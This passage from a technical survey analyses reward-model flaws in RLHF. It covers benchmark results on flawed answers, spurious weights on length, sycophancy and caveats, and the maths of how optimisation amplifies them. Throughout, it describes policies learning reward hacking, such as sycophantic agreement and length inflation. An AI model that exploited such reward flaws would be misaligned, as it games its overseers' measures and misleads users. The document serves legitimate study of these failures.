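To study flaws without this interference from style, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average 1% longer. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark for judging whether an answer follows instructions.

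On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, the eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases. The differences are much larger when the results are split by flaw, as a selection of the flaws shows.

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest of the eight models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87.1% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Bends its reasoning towards the user's preferred outcome | 51.4% | 98.6% | 83.8% |
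| Cites invented sources | 33.9% | 98.4% | 76.8% |
| States factual errors confidently | 61.7% | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Adds citations that don't support the point | 46.3% | 95.5% | 70.5% |
| Follows an altered instruction | 43.5% | 95.7% | 67.7% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 44.8% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| Removes appropriate caveats | 21.4% | 77.1% | 60.0% |

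A rate near 50% suggests that the flaw has little consistent effect on the score, and a rate far below 50% suggests that the model rewards the flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest rate in the table, preferring the answer with its caveats intact in only 15 of 70 pairs (21%). FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B did so in 28 of 70 (40%). These two models seem to reward the removal of caveats. The other six preferred the intact answer at least 57% of the time.

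This seems to conflict with the strong penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found. One model, Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B, was included in both tests. It lost the most accuracy of the five when correct answers opened with an admission of uncertainty, yet it scored legal answers higher with their caveats than without them in 71% of pairs. The wording may explain the difference. A legal caveat such as "generally" or "in most cases" qualifies a claim, while "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the whole answer. The model may treat these as separate features, in which case a single weight for "hedging" would misdescribe it.

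Omissions are a more general weakness. No model recognised a missing part of a legal test in more than 79% of pairs, although six of the eight caught every reversal of the burden of proof. Unlike a reversal, which puts a false statement into the answer, an omission leaves every remaining sentence true. The scores don't show whether a model failed to detect the gap or detected it and gave it too little weight. Better knowledge of the law would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

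Sensitivity to relevance varies more between models. RM-Mistral-7B preferred an answer to the actual question over an answer to a similar one in only 45% of pairs, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did so in 90%. These pairs come from LLMBar, where the off-topic answers can also be more polished, so part of the failure may be a preference for style. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the worst model on caveats, was among the best on relevance, with 86% on similar questions and 93% on altered instructions.

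Size alone did not prevent these failures. The largest model, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, behind Skywork models with 3 billion (82.8%) and 8 billion (84.1%). It beat the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 by ten points, so size probably helps when the training is similar. But for removed caveats, the two InternLM2 models scored 77% and 74%, a difference well within the margin of error for 70 pairs.

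### Scores for every one-word answer

All these tests start with a feature that someone already suspected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

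All ten models gave most answers low scores and a few much higher ones. Christian and colleagues tested how finely the models distinguish good answers from bad ones, using lists of words that experts had rated for sentiment. In eight of the ten models, the score changed more per point of sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Such a model separates excellent answers from good ones better than it separates terrible answers from poor ones. During training, it would give a policy little extra reward for moving from a terrible answer to a poor one.

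The pattern depends on how the question is framed. When the researchers asked for the "worst" thing instead, negative words scored higher, and on average the scores became more sensitive to differences among them, but this reversal appeared in only five of the ten models. The "worst" scores were also not simply the "best" scores reversed, since many answers did badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends", did well on both. The prompt can therefore change both the size and the sign of the weight these models give to sentiment.

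Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment.

| Question | Models favouring common words | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

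Sentiment explains much of the effect for the two positive questions but not for the negative one. The remaining preference has no obvious connection to quality, and Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the language models the reward models are built on. Reward models can also give high scores to text far from ordinary language, such as ungrammatical strings containing emoji.

The ten models often ranked words differently, even when they came from the same developer. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave high scores to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery", and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank words similarly, and sharing a base model made their rankings slightly more alike.

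To compare reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They had the reward models score more than 7,000 of these entries as the "greatest" thing, person or concept. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two reward models would order a random pair of entries the same way about 78% of the time, and a reward model and the users would do so about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one gave its top score to "Sports bra" and another to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics.

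Some disagreement with the users is expected, because they saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and do not represent the general population. Reward models also usually score paragraphs rather than one-word answers, so these rankings may be a poor guide to how the models score longer text.

A few differences are still too large to dismiss. Users ranked "Black people" at about 203, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. Both GRM models also gave neutral words for minority groups some of their lowest scores as answers to the original question. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training. A reward model could then learn to penalise mentions of a group along with abuse directed at it.

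## Why do reward models learn the wrong weights?

A reward model can overvalue a feature even if its training works as intended. The raters may like the feature themselves, or it may tend to appear in better answers in the training data. It may also be easier for a network to learn than quality is. And if several reward functions fit the same comparisons, the data alone cannot determine the weights. Rater bias and correlations in the training data are the best-supported causes. The theory about ease of learning comes mostly from image classifiers. In principle, several reward functions can certainly fit the same comparisons, but it is hard to say how much this matters in practice.

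### Labels that favour a feature

If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will learn to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out what kind of preference is enough to cause this. They take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. For each pair with one answer of each type, P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. The bias statistic B is the average of the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), over all pairs. The log-odds are 0 when P is 50%, 0.41 when it is 60% and −4.6 when it is 1%.

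Their first theorem assumes that raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, that data are unlimited and that the network is flexible enough to fit them. Under these assumptions, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. The log-odds for a pair equal the difference between its two scores, so the average log-odds over all pairs equal the difference between the two average scores.

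A majority for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that agreeing answers score higher on average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0, while 90% of correcting answers score −0.41 and the other 10% are so convincing that they score 4.6. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but correcting answers score 0.09 higher on average because their few high scores outweigh the many slightly negative ones.

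Real choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a further theorem allows for error. If ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

average score for agreeing − average score for correcting ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.22. Agreement is then guaranteed to score higher if raters choose it at least 56% of the time in every pair. With δ = 0.01, the term is 2.0 and the required share rises to 89%, so the guarantee is weak when some comparisons are nearly unanimous.

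Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models. Either way, the bias favours whichever stance the user takes, so a dataset that covers both sides of a dispute equally can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

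The theorems show what biased labels would do, but they don't measure how biased real labels are. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Biased labels would produce this result, but the other causes could too, and the test did not examine the labels.

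### From a mild excess to a strong correlation

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured both the labels and the scores. They trained Llama 7B reward models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instructions determined the label.

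To measure length bias, they generated eight answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' scores with their lengths. They then repeated the training on balanced data, dropping pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each length difference.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Length–score correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after balancing |
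|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when raters only slightly favor longer answers, because the correlation does not measure the size of the weight on length. A model that gave a tiny bonus per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1, even if raters chose the longer answer only 51% of the time. The correlation is high when the model has learned little besides length. This may be why WebGPT has the highest correlation even though its raters favored longer answers the least. Its reward model was only six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

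Balancing removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that longer answers winning more often caused it there. The reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT data was barely more accurate than chance, though that dataset was also smaller. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. One possible reason is that RLCD's answers average only 45 tokens, and a slightly longer answer may be more helpful. A reward model that scored only helpfulness would then still give longer answers higher scores.

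### Features that accompany quality

No rater chose the longer answers in RLCD, so the excess there must come from how the language model wrote the two sets. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what a reward model learns from data of this type. If separate processes generate the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt independently, the best-fitting score is

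r(x,y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the answer under the two processes. The score rises with anything more common among chosen answers, whatever the reason. For example, if 30% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones contain a list, and they differ in nothing else, a list is worth log(0.3/0.2) − log(0.7/0.8), or 0.54 points. Christian and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism for the low scores of neutral words for minority groups.

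Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how such correlations affect individual weights. They distinguish core features, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, which do not. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the same analysis applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features.

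Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(w · d), and its average gradient with respect to the weights w is −E[(1 − σ(w · d))d]. While the score gaps are small, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, so the gradient vanishes when

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ, where μ = E[d] and Σ = E[ddᵀ].

With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, this gives

w_s = 2(Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

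Two terms in the formula can produce a spurious weight. The term with μ_s is nonzero if chosen answers have more (or less) of the spurious feature on average. The term with Σ_cs is nonzero if differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the core feature. Moya and colleagues call the effect of this second term leakage. The table shows how the two terms combine when μ_c is 0.2 and both Σ_cc and Σ_ss are 1.

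| Situation | μ_s | Σ_cs | Weight on c | Weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Both, cancelling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both, with a larger mean difference | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Leakage alone gives the spurious feature a negative weight when that feature is positively correlated with quality. This could help explain why the newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalise long answers. If developers remove pairs until longer answers stop winning more often than shorter ones, μ_s for length is zero. But if the longer answers that remain are still somewhat better on average, the formula gives length a negative weight. The correlations that Singhal and colleagues found after balancing are negative, as predicted, but small.

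Moya and colleagues prove that if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero, the spurious weight is also nonzero, unless the two terms cancel exactly. They treat cancellation as negligible, but it occurs in an important case. Suppose the labels depend only on c, the reward model can measure c exactly, and s is half of c plus unrelated noise. The average difference in s is then half that in c, as in the third row, and the weight on s is zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, minimising the loss recovers the correct probabilities for the pairs in the data. This leads to the same conclusion, because c alone determines those probabilities here.

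When the labels match true quality perfectly and data are unlimited, training puts weight on a spurious feature only if the feature improves the prediction of the labels beyond what the measured core features allow, or if training stops before the weights settle. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper, therefore goes too far when it says, without this qualification, that training puts weight on spurious features even under those conditions. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on core features, which were correlated with spurious ones. The spurious weights grew early in training and then gradually fell, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the value the formula predicts.

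When the terms do not cancel, more data of the same kind cannot help, because extra comparisons improve the estimates of μ and Σ without changing their true values. Moya and colleagues express this as a bound on how much worse the trained weights perform in a new setting than the best weights for that setting. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but the other part depends on how the spurious correlation has changed and does not shrink as n grows.

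They tested this with a small neural network whose core features were noisy measurements of a hidden quality. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. Price and rating mattered in this task, while building age and lobby size were only correlated with them. Accuracy was 92% with the training correlations, 74% without them and 64% when they were reversed.

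These experiments show that the mechanism works in networks for which the formula is not exact. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real preference data, because the correlation in the hotel data was 0.99, far stronger than the link between length and preference in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. The reliance does not harm predictions as long as the correlation holds. To reduce it, developers have to change the distribution of the data, for example by adding pairs of equally good answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further.

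### Features that are easier to learn

The network may learn a spurious feature early and keep it if training stops too soon, even when the final weight on that feature would be zero. At the start of training, all score gaps are zero, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's mean difference μ, without correcting for the correlation between features. In the third row of the table above, the first step raises the weight on s by half as much as the weight on c, although the final weight on s is zero.

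*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives a condition under which a spurious feature dominates early training. The theorem concerns classifiers rather than reward models. It assumes that inputs consist of random noise plus a few strong directions that carry the core and spurious features (a spiked covariance model). It also assumes that the network is so wide that its weights barely move, which makes training it resemble fitting a linear model (the neural tangent kernel regime).

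Let k_c and k_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. The condition is

k_s(2α − 1) > k_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the correct label minus the share in which it disagrees. If the condition holds, then for an initial period of training the expected output favours the correct label in the first group of examples and the wrong label in the second. The loss is therefore below log 2, the loss from guessing, for the first group and above it for the second.

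If α is 90%, the spurious feature only has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If α is 55.7%, the share of WebGPT pairs won by the longer answer, it has to be almost nine times as strong. A ratio that large is conceivable, because length is much easier to compute than the accuracy of a long answer, but the theorem doesn't specify the strengths, so the actual ratio can't be derived from it.

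Fazla and Hashemi illustrate the effect with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds usually appear against land and waterbirds against water. In a standard image network, the response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. An important difference is that a reward model starts as a trained language model, which may already represent correctness. The theorem also describes only the start of training, and a network that learns the background first can still learn about the bird later.

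Singhal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For each training pair, they averaged the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers over several passes through the data. Most of these averages were near zero. When the reward model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that was the preferred one. The network could have learned length first, or it could have never learned much else, and averages over training cannot distinguish between these explanations.

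To test whether a small set of easy examples caused the length bias, they also retrained on roughly the half of the data with low confidence. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three. Easy examples may contribute to length bias, but they do not seem to be its main source.

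### Comparisons that fit several reward functions

Comparisons never determine a reward function completely. The constant that can be added to every score is harmless, but a more serious gap concerns pairs of answers that nobody compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

E[KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)],

where the average runs over the pairs in the data, weighted by how often they occur. Rare pairs count for little and missing pairs for nothing. The same formula describes what happens if no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences: training finds the closest fit on the common pairs, possibly at the expense of the rare ones.

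Suppose a dataset compares direct answers only with other direct answers, and hedged answers only with other hedged ones. Adding five points to the score of every hedged answer would not change the loss, so the data contain no information about the weight on hedging. Or suppose the better answer in every pair is also the longer one. A reward model that scores quality and one that scores length would choose the same winner every time, and distinguishing them would require a pair in which the better answer is shorter.

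In such cases, the starting network and the training method determine which solution emerges. Reward models that predict held-out choices about equally well can depend on length to very different degrees, as the random-pairing experiment of Singhal and colleagues shows. They added pairs in which the reward model had to prefer an answer to the actual prompt, even a previously rejected one, over an answer taken from a different prompt. On RLCD, accuracy stayed at 80% while the correlation between length and score fell from 0.67 to 0.43. On WebGPT, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5% while the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35.

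A preference label also doesn't show why people chose an answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one, and compared their critiques with ones people had written for the same pairs. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by RM-R1, a reward model with seven billion parameters. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because guessing a number is much harder than guessing which of two answers people preferred.

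The judge in this test, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted a critique as flawed if it did not match the main points of the human one, so some of the flawed critiques may have given different but valid reasons. A written critique may also fail to reflect what determined the choice. The figures are only rough evidence about the reasons behind a score, but they show that rewarding correct choices does not ensure sound explanations.

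### When quality is hard to measure

A reward model can also put weight on a spurious feature because the model measures quality poorly. Suppose true quality c and a spurious feature s each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The true reward is c alone. The reward model receives s and a noisy measurement z = c + noise, where the noise has variance v and is unrelated to c and s. We look for the weights w_z and w_s for which w_z z + w_s s predicts c with the smallest average squared error.

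The weights have to satisfy one equation for each input:

(1 + v)w_z + 0.5w_s = 1

0.5w_z + w_s = 0.5

The solution is

w_z = 0.75 / (0.75 + v), w_s = 0.5v / (0.75 + v).

| Variance of the noise | Weight on measured quality | Weight on s | Variance explained using both | Variance explained using z alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 57% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 37% | 20% |

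When the measurement is exact, the spurious feature gets no weight despite its correlation with quality. This is the cancellation in Moya and colleagues' analysis. As the measurement gets worse, s carries information about c that z does not, so the best predictor gives s more weight. Per standard deviation, the weights on z and s are 0.61 and 0.29 when v is 1, and 0.35 and 0.42 when v is 4. The spurious feature gets more weight than measured quality once v exceeds 3.

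In this example, poor measurement of quality is enough to produce the wrong weights, even though nothing is wrong with the labels, the amount of data or the training. Random errors by raters would not produce them, since adding unrelated noise to the target c leaves the best weights unchanged. Removing s would make the predictions worse, so a developer who selects reward models by their accuracy on similar data would keep it. But an answer that gains one unit of s and no quality would score 0.42 points higher when v is 4.

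The example suggests that reward models should depend more on style when errors are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench results fit this prediction. A richer style seldom outweighed a suitable refusal, but in the chat category it often outweighed a correct answer. The comparison is not a clean test, because refusals and harmful replies differ in more than how easy they are to recognise. A better test would keep the preference data fixed and vary only how well the network can detect errors, for example by training reward models from base models with different knowledge of the subject.

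## How does optimisation turn a reward model's weights into behaviour?

A reward model's mistaken weights cause harm only when someone uses its scores to train a policy or to choose between answers. How much this optimisation shifts a feature depends on the feature's weight, how much it varies among the reference policy's answers, and which other rewarded features tend to occur with it.

### The policy that maximises the objective

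If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives

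average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term on the right is the same for every π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_β. Shapira and colleagues and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both prove this identity. If imperfect training produces a different policy, the objective falls short of its maximum by β times that policy's KL divergence from π_β.

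The solution reweights the answers that the reference policy already produces. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the point came from correctness or from headings.

### How the frequency of a feature changes

Let g be any feature of an answer, and let ω = exp(r/β)/Z be the factor by which optimisation multiplies the answer's probability. The new average of g is the reference policy's average of gω. Since ω averages 1 under the reference policy, the change in g is

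E_π_β[g] − E_ref[g] = E_ref[gω] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[ω] = Cov_ref(g, ω).

By the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues, a feature becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential weight among the reference policy's answers, whether or not the feature caused the high scores.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem implies that optimisation multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the feature and m₀ is the average among those without it. If the ratio is 2, a feature found in 20% of answers rises to 33%, while one found in 1% rises only to 2%. Shapira and colleagues infer that optimisation can add little sycophancy if the reference policy almost never agrees with a user's mistake. That holds only while the ratio is moderate, because a ratio of 1,000 would raise 1% to 91%.

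Under weak optimisation, when β is large compared with the differences in score, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and the change becomes

E_π_β[g] − E_ref[g] ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β.

For a yes-or-no feature with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between answers with and without it. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any optimisation strength, the average of g changes as 1/β increases at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the current policy. Measurements on the reference policy's answers therefore predict how the average first changes, but later changes depend on what the policy is writing by then.

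The weak form also implies that a regression on the reference policy's answers predicts the early drift of every listed feature, even if its coefficients are poor estimates of causal effects, as with length in the earlier example of a reward model that rewards only headings. Least squares with a constant leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every listed feature. A feature's covariance with the score is therefore the sum of its covariances with all the listed features, including itself, each multiplied by the corresponding regression coefficient. These covariances must be computed among answers to the same prompt, because the policy cannot exchange an answer to one prompt for an answer to another.

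*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same covariance formula and uses it to forecast the effects of optimisation before training. Developers can sample answers from the reference policy, score them, and estimate how much any second reward would change. The forecast gets harder as optimisation gets stronger, because a few high-scoring samples receive most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, this reweighting needs about e^KL samples per prompt, which is about 7 at 2 nats and 1,100 at 7 nats.

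Best-of-n has a formula of its own. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. If ties are negligible, a given draw wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so Shapira and colleagues obtain

E_best-of-n[g] − E_ref[g] = n · Cov_ref(g, U^(n−1)).

Raising n puts more weight on the very top of the ranking. The table compares a feature found in exactly the top tenth of answers with one found in exactly the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

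| Answers drawn (n) | Feature of the top tenth | Feature of the 50th to 90th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 56% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 16 | 81% | 19% |

Answers with the second feature score above average, so mild selection makes them more common. Stronger selection replaces them with answers that score even higher. A developer who tested only n = 4 would see these answers become more common and wrongly expect the same at n = 16.

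### Reward gaps and sycophancy

The finding that agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts comes from an experiment Shapira and colleagues designed around this theory. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. Agreeing answers scored higher for a slightly larger share of the prompts with a challenge. The share was similar for three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger model did not help within that range.

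Part of the gap may reflect style. Shapira and colleagues generated the agreeing answers by instructing a language model to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, and the correcting answers by telling it to put accuracy first and recheck carefully if challenged. The two sets could therefore differ in confidence, warmth and length as well as in agreement, and they acknowledge that they did not control for this. Many reward models heavily penalise expressions of doubt, so the confound could be large.

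A second experiment used ordinary answers. The researchers split the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where it had scored lower. They then ran best-of-n with the same reward model on a different, instruction-tuned language model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic in the first group and less sycophantic in the second.

The theorem already guarantees that best-of-n amplifies whatever is overrepresented among a policy's highest-scoring answers. The experiment adds evidence that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicts the direction of drift in another model's natural answers. This makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely, though agreement and confidence may also occur together in natural answers.

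Shapira and colleagues also found that the same policy was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because they used an existing checkpoint rather than training one with the reward models whose gaps they had measured.

### Linear rewards and Gaussian features

To connect drift to individual weights, suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w · f, and that the features of the reference policy's answers have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying this density by exp(w · f/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and the mean

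μ + Σw/β.

This is the weak-optimisation formula again, but here it is exact at every β. With two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, the first one moves by

(w₁ + ρw₂) / β

standard deviations. A feature with no weight still drifts if it accompanies a rewarded one. For example, if w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the first feature rises by 0.9 standard deviations. A feature can even move against its own weight. With w₁ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.5, it falls by 0.3 standard deviations, because what it loses through the second feature outweighs its own reward.

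When weights are measured in the features' original units, a feature's own contribution to how far optimisation moves it is its weight times its variance. Optimisation therefore barely moves a feature that barely varies, even if its weight is large, unless the optimisation is strong enough to reach answers in which the feature does vary. For example, a bonus for emoji has little effect on a policy that almost never uses them, but it can greatly change one that uses them in half its answers. This is the practical reason for comparing weights per standard deviation.

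### The angle between proxy and true weights

Now suppose that the true reward is also linear, with weights w\*. Optimising the proxy moves the features by Σw/β, so the true reward changes by w\*ᵀΣw/β. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, measured with Σ⁻¹:

KL = wᵀΣw / (2β²)

Define the length of a weight vector as ‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw), which is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward among the reference policy's answers. Then ‖w‖/β = √(2·KL), and the gain in true reward is

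gain = √(2·KL) · ‖w\*‖ · cos θ, where cos θ = w\*ᵀΣw / (‖w\*‖ ‖w‖).

The cosine is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the reference policy's answers. If it is 1, optimising the proxy works as well as optimising the true reward.

No policy with the same KL divergence could do better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this for a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits the gain to KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this limit is lowest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that, in general, the gain in the optimised reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergence from π_β to π_ref and the KL divergence from π_ref to π_β. When the reward is normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain is again σ√(2·KL).

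The angle formula quantifies the difference between unequal and mistaken weights. The table gives the cosine for standardised features. This cosine is also the share of the best possible gain that optimising the proxy achieves at a given KL divergence.

| Proxy weights (quality, length) | True weights | Correlation of quality and length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
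| 0.3, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

The first proxy loses none of the gain even though its weights are unequal, while the second loses 29% with equal weights. In the last three rows, only the correlation changes. A heavy weight on length does much less damage when longer answers are usually better. When longer answers are usually worse, optimisation lowers quality from the start, even though the reward model gives quality a positive weight.

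In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) reach a related result without assuming linearity or normal distributions. They compare the policy that optimises the true reward with the one that optimises a proxy at the same β. Under weak optimisation, the KL divergence between them is approximately the variance of the difference between the two rewards, divided by 2β². Part of that variance may come only from the proxy's scale, and changing β can remove it. After the best rescaling, the remaining variance is (1 − cos²θ) times the variance of the true reward.

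In the linear case, reaching a given true reward takes 1/cos²θ times as much KL divergence as it would with a perfect proxy, where θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the table's third row, this is ten times as much. As long as cos θ is positive, the true reward keeps rising without limit as KL divergence grows, so wrong weights alone can't explain a policy that first improves and then gets worse.

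### Quality and length

Curvature in the true reward is enough. Suppose quality q and length s are independent and standardised. The reward model scores 0.3q + 0.9s, while the true reward is q − 0.2s², so people dislike answers much longer or much shorter than the reference policy's average. Optimisation raises quality by 0.3/β and length by 0.9/β standard deviations. Since the variance of length stays at 1, the average of s² rises by (0.9/β)², and the change in true reward is

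0.3/β − 0.2 × (0.9/β)² = 0.3/β − 0.162/β².

| β | Rise in quality | Rise in length | KL (nats) | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.11 | +0.11 |
| 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.39 | +0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 7.20 | −1.39 |

At β = 0.5, quality has risen by 0.6 standard deviations and length by 1.8. Because the KL divergence depends on the squares of these shifts, length accounts for 90% of it. As β falls, the true reward peaks near β = 1.08 and drops below its starting value at about β = 0.54. Neither point requires extreme optimisation, since the KL divergence is slightly less than that of picking the best of three answers at the first and about that of picking the best of twelve at the second.

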